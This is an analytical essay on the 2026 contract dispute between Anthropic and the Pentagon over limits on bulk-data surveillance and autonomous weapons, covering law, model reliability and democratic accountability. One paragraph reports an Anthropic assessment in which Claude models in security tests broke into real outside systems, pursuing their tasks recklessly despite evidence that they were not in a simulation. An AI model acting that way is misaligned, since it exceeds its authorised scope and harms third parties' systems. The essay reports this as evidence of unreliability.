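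Records already in a database are a much easier target than cameras. American banks file about 4 million suspicious activity reports with the government each year, an example discussed in Complex Systems' *Cheap cognition and the end of practical obscurity, with Garrison Lovely*. If the average report ran to 2,000 tokens, Patel's 10-cent model could read all of them for about $800. The Pentagon does not run that database, but the commercial data it buys also arrives in one place, ready to search.

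### Reports that the talks failed over bulk data

Press reports suggest that the negotiations finally broke down over purchased data. The Decoder, summarizing reporting by The Atlantic and the New York Times, says that by the morning of February 27, Hegseth's team was prepared to drop phrases such as "as appropriate," which had weakened its promises in earlier drafts. That afternoon Anthropic learned that the Pentagon still wanted to use Claude to analyze bulk data about Americans. The Atlantic's *Inside Anthropic’s Killer-Robot Dispute With the Pentagon* says the data could have included search histories, GPS movements, credit card transactions and questions people had asked a chatbot.

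The Times reported that Michael specifically wanted permission to collect and analyze unclassified commercial data, such as locations and web browsing. It also reported that Anthropic was willing to let the NSA use Claude on classified material gathered under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. If so, Anthropic accepted the use of Claude for surveillance under a statute with court oversight, even on some databases that contain Americans' messages, but objected to its use on data that an agency could buy.

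*Anthropic resumes $200 million US Defense Department contract talks* (Çıtak, 2026) describes the same disagreement as one over wording. Anthropic refused to delete a clause that barred the "analysis of bulk acquired data." The company had already complained publicly that the Pentagon's last offer contained "legalese" that would let the Pentagon ignore the safeguards whenever it liked (Fortune, 2026).

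These accounts rely heavily on unnamed sources, and some of the detail seems to come from Anthropic's side. But they agree with one another and fit Michael's March 4 message that the two sides were "very close," which he would have been unlikely to write if they were still far apart on both limits. Bulk commercial data was probably the last serious obstacle.

Pentagon officials may not have regarded the analysis of purchased data as mass surveillance, which would explain how they could deny any interest in mass surveillance while refusing to rule it out in Anthropic's terms. In early March, Senator Ron Wyden asked Anthropic and three of its rivals whether they prohibited government customers from analyzing such data, according to The Spokesman-Review. This was more useful than asking whether they opposed mass surveillance, since almost any company could say it did.

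The Pentagon may have had good reasons to want the data. Phone location records could help it find a foreign agent who keeps visiting a naval base, or show which of its own soldiers are revealing their positions through a fitness app. Brokers do not separate foreigners' data from Americans' before selling it, so a ban on analyzing bulk data about Americans might hinder ordinary counterintelligence. Lawfare's commentary warned that a ban on all surveillance without individual suspects would cover even monitoring military bases. Anthropic could have addressed this concern by allowing exceptions for particular purposes, but each would have needed careful drafting, and the Pentagon did not want to negotiate its missions with a supplier.

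### Whether the law is enough

Many people who side with the Pentagon argue that Anthropic's limit is redundant for illegal surveillance, which a contract for "any lawful use" already excludes. If some legal surveillance is too intrusive, they say, Congress can prohibit it, and Americans can vote out a Congress that will not. They see a limit on legal surveillance as an attempt to make law by contract.

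The objection has some historical support. Congress has restricted surveillance before, and in *Chatrie* the Supreme Court adapted a 1970s doctrine to the smartphone without an AI company's involvement. In February, Parnell also publicly and unambiguously denied that the Pentagon planned to conduct mass surveillance of Americans, and there is no public evidence that the department was using Claude for that purpose.

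In *The Pentagon Threatens Anthropic*, Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, doubts that whatever is legal is therefore fine. But his main reply to the objection is that the current Pentagon has "basically ignored US law" and nobody should expect it to start complying carefully. Ideally, he writes, Anthropic would wait for an illegal request and challenge it in court, but such a request would probably be so highly classified that the company could not even mention it.

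Alexander's low opinion of this administration will persuade mainly people who already share it, since he gives no examples in that passage. His point about secrecy is stronger because it applies to any administration. A surveillance program can be unlawful for years without any court ruling on it. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), the Supreme Court held that people who feared the government was intercepting their communications could not sue, because they could not show that it was. In 2021, an appeals court ended a challenge by Wikimedia, the foundation behind Wikipedia, because trying the case would have exposed state secrets.

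The NSA's collection of phone records is the best evidence of how broadly the government can interpret "lawful." Under President George W. Bush, government lawyers claimed that the president's constitutional powers allowed him to gather phone and internet records in bulk without a warrant. Senior Justice Department officials threatened to resign over the program, and the government later placed it under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which meets in secret. To justify collecting the phone records, the government came to rely on a section of the 2001 Patriot Act that let investigators obtain records "relevant" to an investigation. As Patel recounts, it argued that Americans' phone records were relevant in bulk because some of them might be useful later.

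The public learned of this in 2013, when Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked classified documents. A few months earlier, the Director of National Intelligence, James Clapper, had told the Senate under oath that the NSA did not collect data on millions of Americans. The guest post attributes his answer to a special meaning of "collect," under which data is not collected until somebody searches it. Clapper later apologized and called the answer erroneous, so it may be a poor example of clever definitions, but it still shows that even Congress could not rely on an official assurance.

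In 2015 a federal appeals court ruled in *ACLU v. Clapper* that the Patriot Act had never authorized the program, and Congress ended it with the USA FREEDOM Act. Judges had supervised the program since 2006 and elected officials shut it down, so a defender of the Pentagon could fairly say that the system worked. But Congress acted only after a leak. Until then, an official could have said in good faith that everything the NSA did with the records was lawful, and a supplier whose contract allowed "any lawful use" would have had no grounds to object.

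A contract that named the practice would have given that supplier grounds, at least on paper. This is the best argument for Anthropic's limit, and it supports the clause about "bulk acquired data" much more than the words "mass surveillance." Government lawyers can give a vague phrase a narrow meaning in secret, just as they gave "relevant" a broad one. A clause that specifies a kind of data and what nobody may do with it is harder to reinterpret.

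Secrecy can hide a breach of contract as well as a breach of law, however, because Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude Gov. Alexander admits in a footnote that he is not sure what would stop the department from agreeing to the limit and then ignoring it. He guesses that Anthropic would refuse to go along, and that the Pentagon would find it hard to sue over classified work. A refusal would help only if the Pentagon still needed something from the company.

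## The limit on autonomous weapons

Amodei opposed mass surveillance on principle, but his main objection to autonomous weapons was that AI is not yet reliable enough to run them. He did not ask for a permanent ban and offered to help make the systems more reliable. According to Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons*, AI companies in general do not oppose autonomous weapons altogether and "just think they're not ready yet."

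In principle, the limit is temporary. The case for it depends on how reliable current models are and how much protection the military's own rules already provide.

### Who chooses the target

The Pentagon's rules are in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which updated a 2012 policy. The directive sorts weapons mainly by who selects the target.

In a semi-autonomous weapon, software may find and rank possible targets, suggest when to fire and guide the missile, as long as an operator decides what to attack. The operator can choose a specific group, such as a particular formation of tanks, but not a general type of target. A drone sent to destroy six tanks beside a bridge is semi-autonomous, but one ordered to destroy any tank of a certain model in the valley is autonomous.

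The directive's definition of autonomous weapons also includes some that an operator watches and can stop, which it calls "operator-supervised." A ship's defenses may work this way against a barrage of missiles, because the crew could not approve every shot in time. A fully autonomous weapon operates without supervision, for example after an enemy has jammed its radio link.

| Who chooses the target | Directive's term | Does it need senior review? | Does Anthropic's limit apply? |
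|---|---|---|---|
| A person, perhaps on AI advice | Semi-autonomous | No | No |
| The weapon, while a person watches and can stop it | Operator-supervised autonomous | Yes, except for some defensive systems that attack only equipment | Unclear |
| The weapon, with nobody supervising | Autonomous | Yes, except for some non-lethal systems used against equipment | Yes, if the force is lethal |

The same weapon can fall into different categories depending on how the military uses it. A "fire and forget" missile finds its target with its own sensor after launch. The directive treats it as semi-autonomous if the crew follows procedures that make it likely the sensor will find only the targets they chose. Tan (2026) sees a critical gap in people's inability to agree on what "autonomous weapons" means, in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*.

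Anthropic's usage policy barred "lethal autonomous warfare," but this wording does not settle the matter either. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes the ban as a safeguard against "fully autonomous weapons systems," so it might not cover supervised weapons. But the directive's definition of autonomous weapons includes supervised ones. A commander would want to know which reading applied before relying on Claude to defend a ship.

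In practice, a large language model is more likely to run in command software than on board a drone. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that software that combines sensor feeds, assigns targets and decides when to strike is selecting and engaging targets as the directive describes. CSIS wants the Pentagon to widen its definition to include such software. The directive currently excludes autonomous systems that "are not weapon systems," so the Pentagon could argue that it doesn't cover command software. Anthropic's limit refers to "warfare," a broader word than "weapon," and would probably stop Claude from choosing targets for a fleet of drones, even if each drone only followed orders.

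### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The directive requires designers to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" whenever a weapon uses force, but it does not require a person to approve each attack. A commander might exercise enough judgment before the weapon takes off by deciding where it can operate, for how long and against which targets.

Military leaders sometimes promise more than the directive requires. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) quotes a March post by Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East: "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot." The directive would let the Pentagon field a weapon that fires without a human making that final decision.

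The phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" is vague, and Human Rights Watch (2023) criticized the Pentagon for not clarifying it in the latest revision. The Pentagon had a diplomatic reason to keep the wording. An annotated guide from CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, notes that the phrase has been a central part of the US position in United Nations talks on autonomous weapons.

The directive requires three senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before formal development begins: the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They check that the design allows for human judgment, accounts for the risk to people and objects that are not targets, and keeps attacks within the time and area the commander intended. The project must also have a testing plan and a preliminary legal review. Before the weapon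 enters service, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research and engineering, and the three officials review the test results. A substantial change, such as a new algorithm or a new kind of target, requires another review.

Michael, who negotiated with Amodei, is the under secretary for research and engineering, so he has a formal role in deciding whether the Pentagon should develop an autonomous weapon. His office also oversees the setting of minimum reliability standards. The directive aims to reduce unintended attacks "to acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission, but it gives no maximum error rate.

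The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need." The directive does not ban any type of autonomous weapon, and War on the Rocks, a national security publication, calls the belief that it does a common myth.

The directive is also only a department policy, which the Pentagon can rewrite without Congress. The law of war would still apply to any weapon the Pentagon approved. Attackers must distinguish civilians from military targets and must not cause civilian harm that is excessive for the military advantage they expect. Corn, an adjunct law professor, told ABC17 News that a commander needs "a confidence level" that an autonomous system will stay within those bounds. But under a contract for "any lawful use," the Pentagon would decide how much confidence was enough. Anthropic's limit adds a prohibition found in neither the directive nor the law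 of war, and the Pentagon cannot waive it alone.

### Changes in 2026

*National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump issued on June 5, orders the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The deadline for the update fell in early September, but it is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued it, so the 2023 text is still the best guide to the rules.

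Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and Marine combat veteran, asked Hegseth about the order a week after Trump signed it. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) quotes his warning that an update weakening safeguards and disrupting reviews "risks friendly fire and civilian harm incidents." He added that an enemy might trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing such an incident, because the host country might then restrict American use of its bases or airspace. A Senate committee had voted on June 10 to write the review process into law.

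The military may also have changed its guidance on targeting. SoftwareSeni's *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?*, which summarizes a June 25 Bloomberg report, describes a revised doctrine that the Pentagon approved in April without disclosing it. Commanders would supervise strikes that an AI system initiates, instead of approving each one in advance, and might have only seconds to veto one. The Pentagon has not released the text, and a secondhand summary is weak evidence of its exact terms. If the summary is right, the military is moving toward supervised autonomy, where the scope of Anthropic's limit is least clear.

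Meanwhile, the Pentagon is seeking far more money for autonomous warfare. The budget request for its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which it set up in late 2025 with $225 million, was roughly $54 billion for fiscal year 2027, according to CSIS. In September, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring military drone operations together (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). By early December, the command's planners had an internal memo with near-term deadlines for establishing it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

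### What Claude could still do, and the strike on Minab

Even with the limit in force, Claude could do most of the work that leads up to a strike. It could search intelligence reports, propose a building as a target and draft a plan to attack it, provided that a person made the decision. The military calls the steps from finding a target to attacking it the "kill chain." In an interview with Task & Purpose, David Deptula, a retired Air Force general who planned much of the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, distinguished between "AI supporting the kill chain and AI controlling the kill chain." Anthropic made roughly the same distinction.

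Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report that an Army corps using Maven, the targeting system that once ran on Claude, did with 20 people what had required 2,000 in 2003. That leaves far fewer people to notice a mistake. An officer who had to approve 300 proposed targets in a ten-hour shift would still formally choose the targets, but he would have only two minutes for each.

A strike on a school in Minab, Iran, during the 2026 war raised the question of whether AI had contributed to the mistake. Amodei said in June that he did not know whether the military had used Claude in connection with the strike, and that such use would not have broken Anthropic's limits. His uncertainty is believable because the company could not see how the Pentagon was using its model. He also seems right about the limits, as long as a person approved the target.

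But this position is awkward for a company whose objection is about reliability. Suppose a model working from outdated records described a school as a barracks. An officer who saw only the model's summary might approve a strike in good faith, and the children would be in as much danger as if the model had fired the weapon. There is no public evidence that this happened at Minab, but the example suggests that human approval protects civilians only if the person approving the strike has the time and the independent information to find the model's mistakes.

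Anthropic can reply that a person who might catch an error is better than no person. Requiring that person is a reasonable limit, and it leaves the military most of what it wants from AI. But it would do little about the unreliable advice that commanders may already be getting.

### How reliable current models are

The best recent evidence comes from tests unrelated to weapons. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Google researchers Kelly and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that people find easy. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try. When the researchers required consistently correct answers across repeated tries and close variants of a question, the average fell to 86 percent. Mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73 percent of wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with images than with text.

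Both results matter for a weapon that has to recognize objects. It must identify an ambulance from any angle and in any weather, so consistency matters more to a commander than a good score on one attempt. But the test questions were built from ones that some model had already gotten wrong, so the scores probably make the models look worse than a random sample of easy questions would.

*HumanSightBench* (2026) also found that models are consistently weak at visual tasks that people find easy. Its 2,876 short questions range from reading text in pictures to tracking objects. Its developers removed ambiguous questions and verified the answers, so that a model's mistakes would more likely come from poor perception than from misunderstanding the task.

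*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) examined four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. Testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a setup error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment. The report supports Anthropic's argument about reliability, and it is more credible because it also embarrasses the company.

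In the four incidents, Claude's mistake was to keep relying on what it had been told despite evidence against it. A weapon could fail in a similar way if its instructions described an area as free of civilians and its camera then showed a family. It would have to put the camera footage ahead of the instructions.

Neither *Humanity's First Exam* nor Anthropic's assessment tested a weapon, so neither gives an error rate for one. The military might use a smaller program trained on data from its own sensors, which could recognize tanks better than a general-purpose model. But nobody in these tests was trying to fool the models with decoys or camouflage, as an enemy would. The tests do show that models much newer than those Amodei was writing about still fail at things people find easy.

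A weapon that rarely makes mistakes is still likely to make one if it makes enough decisions. If each decision has an independent chance *p* of being wrong, the chance of at least one mistake in *n* decisions is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Suppose a weapon wrongly identifies 1 percent of the objects it examines. The chance of at least one mistake is about 10 percent after 10 decisions and 63 percent after 100. Over 1,000 decisions, the weapon would make about ten mistakes. Cutting the error rate to 0.1 percent would still leave a 63 percent chance of at least one mistake in 1,000 decisions.

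A careful human check could greatly reduce these numbers. At an error rate of 1 percent, a system would make ten mistakes in 1,000 decisions. An operator who caught nine of them would leave one, while an operator who had only seconds to check and caught one would leave nine.

However, mistakes by copies of the same model are unlikely to be independent. If snow makes one drone mistake a tractor for a missile launcher, it may do the same to every drone in the area. The average number of mistakes over a year might not change, but more of them would happen on the same day, before anyone could find the cause.

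### Human error, testing and rival militaries

People make terrible mistakes in war as well. Soldiers get tired, frightened and angry, and sometimes shoot civilians or their own side. A fair test would compare an autonomous weapon with the troops who would otherwise make the decision, under the same conditions. If the weapon killed fewer civilians, insisting on human control would mean more civilian deaths. This is a good argument against a permanent ban, which Anthropic did not seek. It is a weaker argument for using today's models, because *Humanity's First Exam* found failures on questions that people find easy, and because a flaw in one model can affect thousands of weapons at once.

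The Pentagon's defenders can also argue that the military already knows how to test weapons. The directive calls for realistic trials against "adaptive adversaries," and the military can test a model with classified sensors and tactics that Anthropic has never seen. Anthropic knows more about how its model behaves in general, but less about combat. That doesn't settle whether the company or the government should have the final word on reliability. Meanwhile, Liang reports that the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the office that oversees operational testing by two-thirds. If Congress agrees, the cut will come as the military buys many more autonomous systems.

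One argument against the limit is that a military that waits to develop autonomous weapons could fall behind its rivals. Most drones need a constant link to an operator, which an enemy can jam. CSIS estimates that drones carry out about 80 percent of strike missions on both sides of the war in Ukraine, and that a single small attack drone can require three to six people. A drone that could finish its mission alone would be harder to stop and would need fewer soldiers near the front. War on the Rocks makes a similar case about the Indo-Pacific, where American forces might have to fight without reliable communications.

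Russia could field fully autonomous weapons first. CSIS reports that Russia is developing a fully autonomous drone, the V2U, without the ethical and regulatory limits that Western countries observe. "Indefinite caution is not a neutral posture," CSIS argues, because Russia is learning from every engagement. But CSIS describes Russia's progress inconsistently: it says in one place that nobody has fielded a drone with true autonomy from start to finish, and in another that Russia is "already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine." Russia may well be ahead in combat experience, but there is little evidence that it has a reliable autonomous weapon.

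CSIS also makes a fairly cautious recommendation, that the US military begin experimenting with autonomy in training and exercises, where it can learn how the systems fail. This is compatible with Amodei's offer of joint research and does not require putting an unreliable model in charge of lethal force now. The threat from rivals is a strong reason to test quickly, but it would justify fielding autonomous weapons before they were reliable only if falling behind seemed more dangerous than the weapons' mistakes.

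An agreement between governments could reduce that pressure. Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China's account was that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control," according to Thorbecke (2026) in *The AI arms race has a new front*. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further. He said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, Voice of America (2026) reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...*

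No written statement released after the talks contained that agreement, and neither government has explained how the other could verify it. "Involved" could mean that a person approves every target, or that a commander switches on a weapon that then selects targets without further approval, which Directive 3000.09 already allows.

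## Whether vendors or elected officials should decide

Anthropic could be right about surveillance law and about how often its models fail, and still be the wrong party to set limits on the military. Many of its critics take this view. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Decisions about how the military uses force belong to officials who answer to voters.
2. A vendor that limits what the military may do with its product moves part of those decisions to an executive nobody elected.
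3. Therefore, vendors should not set such limits.

Hegseth wrote in his February 27 post that the president and the American people would determine the future of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives" (the Effective Altruism Forum thread *Department of War* reproduces the post in full). Michael had made the argument more carefully earlier that month, in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon CTO urges Anthropic to ‘cross the Rubicon’ on military AI* (2026). He said that Congress writes bills, the president signs them and agencies turn them into regulations, and that it would not be democratic for a single vendor to add its own rules "above and beyond what Congress has passed."

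In Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment*, the technology analyst Ben Thompson asks what the standard should be, if not the laws of an elected Congress. He thinks Anthropic's answer is to leave the decision to Amodei, who is "not elected and not accountable to the public." He quotes a post in which Palmer Luckey, the founder of the defense company Anduril, asks, "Should our military be regulated by our elected leaders, or corporate executives?" Thompson shares Anthropic's unease about surveillance but wants new laws to deal with it.

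Hardly anyone in the debate rejects the first premise, and Amodei accepts that the Pentagon makes military decisions. But Congress and the executive branch both answer to voters, and "any lawful use" favors the executive branch because it leaves the choice to the Pentagon wherever Congress has passed no law. Dean Ball, who drafted much of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan before leaving the White House, said in a March interview published by the Hoover Institution (2026) that the administration was claiming the right to decide what is lawful until a court stopped it. This weakens Michael's appeal to Congress, which has said very little about purchased data, for example. Even so, unlike Amodei, a president who uses that freedom badly can be voted out.

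The second premise is more doubtful, because a vendor can limit the military in several ways. It can refuse to sell, sell on conditions, or interfere during an operation. These restrict officials' choices to very different degrees, though the Pentagon's supporters tend to call any of them a veto.

### Refusing to sell

Palmer Luckey thinks a defense company should not even choose its customers. *Palmer Luckey says Silicon Valley has the Pentagon all wrong* (Angelo, 2026) quotes him saying that anyone who wants companies to go beyond what the law requires in deciding whom to work with wants a "corporatocracy." He said he would follow whatever the US government told him about whom he could sell to.

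It is uncontroversial that a government can forbid some sales. Governments bar arms makers from supplying the country's enemies, and Anthropic itself has lobbied for strict export controls on computer chips. But this power does not let a government force a company to sell. Congress can grant that power by statute, as it partly did in the Defense Production Act, but then the duty to sell comes from the statute, not from the Pentagon's wish to buy.

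Luckey's example is Google, which pulled out of Project Maven in 2018 after thousands of employees protested against its work on analyzing drone footage. He warned of a world in which Silicon Valley executives have more power over foreign policy than the president. The outcome does not support his warning, because elected officials lost Google as a supplier but kept their authority over the program. *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) recounts that Palantir quickly took over Google's contract and that the military later used the resulting system for strikes in Iraq, Syria and Iran.

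A vendor that leaves a military project can still do harm. According to Wildeford, in *The Pentagon's War on Anthropic*, analysts who expected AI tools to help with overwhelming amounts of footage had to do without them, and programs that had taken months to plan had to start again. He thinks the Pentagon was justified in concluding that Silicon Valley would abandon it whenever the work became politically inconvenient. But most of this harm came from leaving a project that was already running. A company that declines at the outset does the Pentagon much less harm, if someone else can do the work.

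Robert Wiblin (2026), who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, accuses Luckey of using "believe in democracy" to mean two different things. Elected officials can be entitled to run the military without being entitled to the labor of everyone whose help the military wants. If refusing to sell were undemocratic, an engineer who turned down a job at Anduril would be undemocratic too. Wiblin points out that countries like China and North Korea are the ones where people cannot turn down an offer from the government.

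### Selling on conditions

Anthropic did want to sell to the military, which makes its case harder. In Hyperdimensional's *Clawed*, Ball writes that thousands of companies already put limits in their military contracts. For example, a telecommunications supplier may exclude certain countries, or an aircraft maker may certify a fighter jet only for certain conditions.

But Ball distinguishes technical limits from policy limits. A manufacturer sets a technical limit when it says that its jet is not certified above some altitude and that flying higher voids the warranty. It would be setting a policy limit if it forbade the air force to fly higher. Ball thinks Anthropic's terms felt more like policy limits, that the military probably should not accept such terms, and that companies probably should not ask for them. He adds that no law prohibits these terms, partly because the line between the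 two kinds of limit is hard to draw.

Anthropic's two limits fall on different sides of this distinction. As Ball notes, the limit on autonomous weapons resembles the jet's certification, because Amodei's complaint was that current models are not good enough. The resemblance would be closer if the contract had named a test that would end the restriction, but public accounts of the contract mention none. The limit on mass surveillance is plainly a policy, because Amodei would presumably object even more to a version of Claude that could profile the whole population without error.

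So the democratic argument weighs more heavily against the surveillance limit. But the first premise depends on voters being able to judge their officials and replace them. An official who can track every reporter, organizer and opponent is harder to replace, so a limit on that use may protect the accountability that gives officials their authority. Ball makes a related point when he warns against equating "democratic" control of AI with government control. A limit can therefore block what officials want without undermining democracy, though this does not make Amodei the right person to protect voters, a job that belongs first to Congress and the courts.

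A vendor's condition also requires the buyer's agreement, which the second premise omits. The Biden administration accepted Anthropic's two limits in 2024, and the Trump administration accepted them again when it expanded the arrangement in July 2025. Officials accountable to voters could have declined, but they gave up some of their choice to get a product they wanted.

Critics have two good replies. One is that officials may be bound by terms they never negotiated. Michael, who took over the Pentagon's AI work in August 2025, told Pirate Wires (2026) that he found "25 pages of terms and conditions of things I can't do," including a ban on planning missile strikes and bombings. The other is that the Pentagon might come to rely on a subcontractor's software without realizing that it ran on Claude and carried Anthropic's terms.

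Ball proposes solving the subcontractor problem with a procurement rule that would bar contractors from imposing policy limits on classified AI work or accepting such limits from their suppliers. The Pentagon could write this rule without accusing anyone of being a security risk.

Wiblin thinks a far-sighted secretary of defense might want the limits, because he might trust himself but worry about a less scrupulous successor. The successor could cancel an internal rule alone, but would need the vendor's agreement to change a contract. Hegseth objects to needing that agreement.

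### Vague limits and exceptions

Luckey's most practical objection is that someone has to interpret even a harmless-sounding condition. As Wiblin summarizes him, a ban on targeting innocent civilians raises the questions of who counts as a civilian and what counts as targeting. In the post that Thompson quotes, Luckey raises the same problem with a rule that allows autonomous systems only for defense. An American carrier group off another country's coast may be defending itself, but that country may see it as an attacker. A vendor with a say in how such conditions are interpreted would therefore have a say in military operations.

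Michael said he had gone through scenarios with Anthropic one at a time. In one, hundreds of drones descend on a base at night, too many for people to shoot down, and only an automated laser can stop them. He said Anthropic agreed to an exception. In another, the military has 90 seconds to stop a barrage of hypersonic missiles. Michael said Anthropic was willing to consider an exception for that too, but wanted a call each time, and he complained that he could not know "every exception for a three-million-person department." Anthropic has called his account of the exchange "patently false." Semafor's *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* reports that Amodei told the Pentagon in February that it could use Claude to automate missile defense.

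Whoever is right about the conversation, Michael's point about scale is fair, because no contract can list everything a military might need to do. But a contract can describe a category, as the Pentagon's own Directive 3000.09 does when it exempts certain supervised defensive weapons from senior review without listing every possible attack. A clause allowing automated defense against missiles and drones would have covered both of Michael's scenarios, and by his own account Anthropic was open to that.

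In Axios' *Luckey says Pentagon could have been "more forceful" against Anthropic* (2026), Luckey adds that if every vendor set its own limits, planners would have to check each operation against "these five different companies' versions." An officer using software from all five might have to obey the strictest limits, or find out which model had produced which part of a plan. This is a strong argument for one set of terms for all vendors, but not for any particular terms, because a standard contract could include a limit on surveillance as easily as it could include "any lawful use."

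Despite his talk of democracy, Luckey told Axios that somebody could probably have gotten "something equivalent to those policies" by raising the matter in the right way and not antagonizing the wrong people. If so, the Pentagon could tolerate the limits, at least in some form, and objected to who appeared to be imposing them.

### Intervening during an operation

The democratic argument is most convincing when a vendor can stop a particular operation. In the best-known case, Elon Musk refused in September 2022 to let Ukraine use Starlink, his company SpaceX's satellite internet service, for a surprise attack on Russian forces in Crimea, according to Copp (2023), in *Can Elon Musk be trusted to provide Starlink internet service in combat?*. Musk said the attack would have broken terms of use that limited military use to defense, according to CEPA, a Washington think tank. People disagreed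 about whether he had switched the service off or had never switched it on, but CEPA notes that the effect was the same.

A commander in that position cannot find another supplier in time. The executive is judging one attack, perhaps on poor information, and the public may not learn his reasons until much later. The attack was Ukraine's, so Musk did not overrule any American official, but US commanders could easily imagine themselves in Ukraine's place.

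HotAir's *Who Controls the Kill Switch?* (2026) argues that the problem would be the same under "the most patriotic, internationalist, apolitical CEO imaginable." That seems right, because the objection is to the power itself, and a good executive might sell the company or retire.

Michael had this danger in mind after the raid that captured Maduro. Fortune (2026) quotes him wondering what would happen if the software failed or refused a task in the next such fight "and we left our people at risk." But Anthropic could not access Claude Gov or switch it off, so it lacked Musk's power. The phone call that Michael described came closest to that power, because a vendor that has to interpret a condition while troops wait for the answer is intervening in the operation.

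A contract could limit how the military uses a model and let the vendor sue over a violation or decline to renew, but never interrupt service. GovExec's *Pentagon Looking to Make Sure SpaceX Doesn’t Abandon Them in War* (2024) reports that after SpaceX restricted Ukraine's use of Starlink, Pentagon leaders considered contracts, based on a type from the 1950s, that would stop satellite companies from cutting off service in wartime. Airlines have long had this kind of arrangement with the military, promising in advance to provide planes in an emergency. Amodei offered something similar in February, when he said Claude would stay available "for as long as required" while the Pentagon moved to another provider.

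### The comparison with a missile maker

Semafor reported that the military believes it should decide how to use AI, as it does with any other technology or weapon it buys. Wildeford cites Raytheon as a comparison, since it makes missiles but does not tell the Pentagon where to aim them. He calls the Pentagon's principle "entirely defensible."

This argument is defensible, but Anthropic wanted to exclude two kinds of use regardless of the target, and was not asking to choose targets. Missile makers also do not sell on the terms the Pentagon demanded from Anthropic. Ball told the Hoover Institution that a missile contract "does not say you can use the missile for all lawful use," and that experts in procurement law consider the phrase abnormal.

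A missile contract has little need for such a phrase because the missile's design already limits its use. A missile has a certain range and warhead and cannot be used for surveillance, so officials know roughly what they will do with it when they order it. A single copy of Claude can summarize a supply report, help plan a raid or compile a file on a journalist. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) observed that, unlike a gun or a jet engine, AI has military uses that keep changing. Since Claude's design does not separate these uses, somebody has to separate them with rules. The comparison with Raytheon is a good reason for the Pentagon to write those rules, but it makes the need for them easy to miss.

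It also assumes that the product is finished when the military receives it. HotAir contrasts AI with a tank, which the government owns and whose "keys don't expire." Software vendors license access and keep control of updates and terms. The contrast is slightly overstated, since a modern fighter jet also depends on its maker for software and spare parts for decades. But a new jet model takes many years to develop, while AI vendors replace their models every few months. During a two-year agreement like Anthropic's, the Pentagon could use several versions of Claude, each with its own strengths and weaknesses.

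This makes permanent terms a bad idea for both sides. A ban that was sensible for one version may be needlessly strict for the next, while a vendor that agrees to "any lawful use" at the start approves uses of models it has not yet built or tested. The aircraft maker tells the air force what each version can safely do and revises the limits as it learns more, which is a better guide than the missile maker's practice. Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons could work this way, but its limit on surveillance could not, because that limit does not depend on the model's quality.

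Thompson prefers a comparison with nuclear weapons. He takes it from Amodei, who had likened selling advanced chips to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Thompson argues that if a private company had developed nuclear weapons and tried to dictate terms to the US military, the government would have every reason to destroy it. He concludes that Anthropic must either accept "a subservient position" or expect the government to ruin it or remove Amodei. He says this argument is separate from the one about democracy, and it concerns whether a state can tolerate a rival power.

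Wiblin answers that Thompson slides from predicting what powerful governments do to telling people to accept it. He also doubts that the theory explains this case, because a government that believed AI companies were building the equivalent of nuclear weapons would try to control all of them, rather than punish one over a contract while buying from its rivals. Thompson concedes that present models are nowhere near powerful enough to rival the US military. His argument may matter a great deal later, but it is a poor explanation of the 2026 dispute over two contract clauses.

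### Dependence on one supplier

Michael recalled that when he told Hegseth how much the Pentagon relied on Claude, it was "a whoa moment for the whole leadership." Claude was then the only advanced model on the military's classified networks. The Pentagon could have rejected Anthropic's conditions only by giving up a tool it was using in operations.

A vendor's conditions constrain the government more when the government depends on that vendor. Officials can turn down a vendor whose terms they dislike if four others offer similar models, but when there is only one vendor, its terms begin to work like regulations. This is the best case for the second premise, and it does not depend on Anthropic having behaved badly.

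Toh and Mullins show that the military's dependence on private companies is much older than AI. During World War II, government planners dictated what industry produced and set prices and wages. From the late 1970s, the government handed more and more development to private companies and lost much of its own ability to build weapons and maintain systems. After the Cold War, the defense industry shrank to a few dominant firms. Taxpayers paid to develop the Maven targeting system, but Palantir owns it and licenses it to the military.

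A vendor with no principles would have the same leverage over the Pentagon. It could raise its prices, neglect repairs or make its system hard to leave. It could also go bankrupt. An "any lawful use" clause protects against none of this, so a military worried about dependence should care more about having alternative suppliers than about the wording of the contract. Without standard terms, though, having several suppliers would also create the patchwork of contract terms that Luckey describes.

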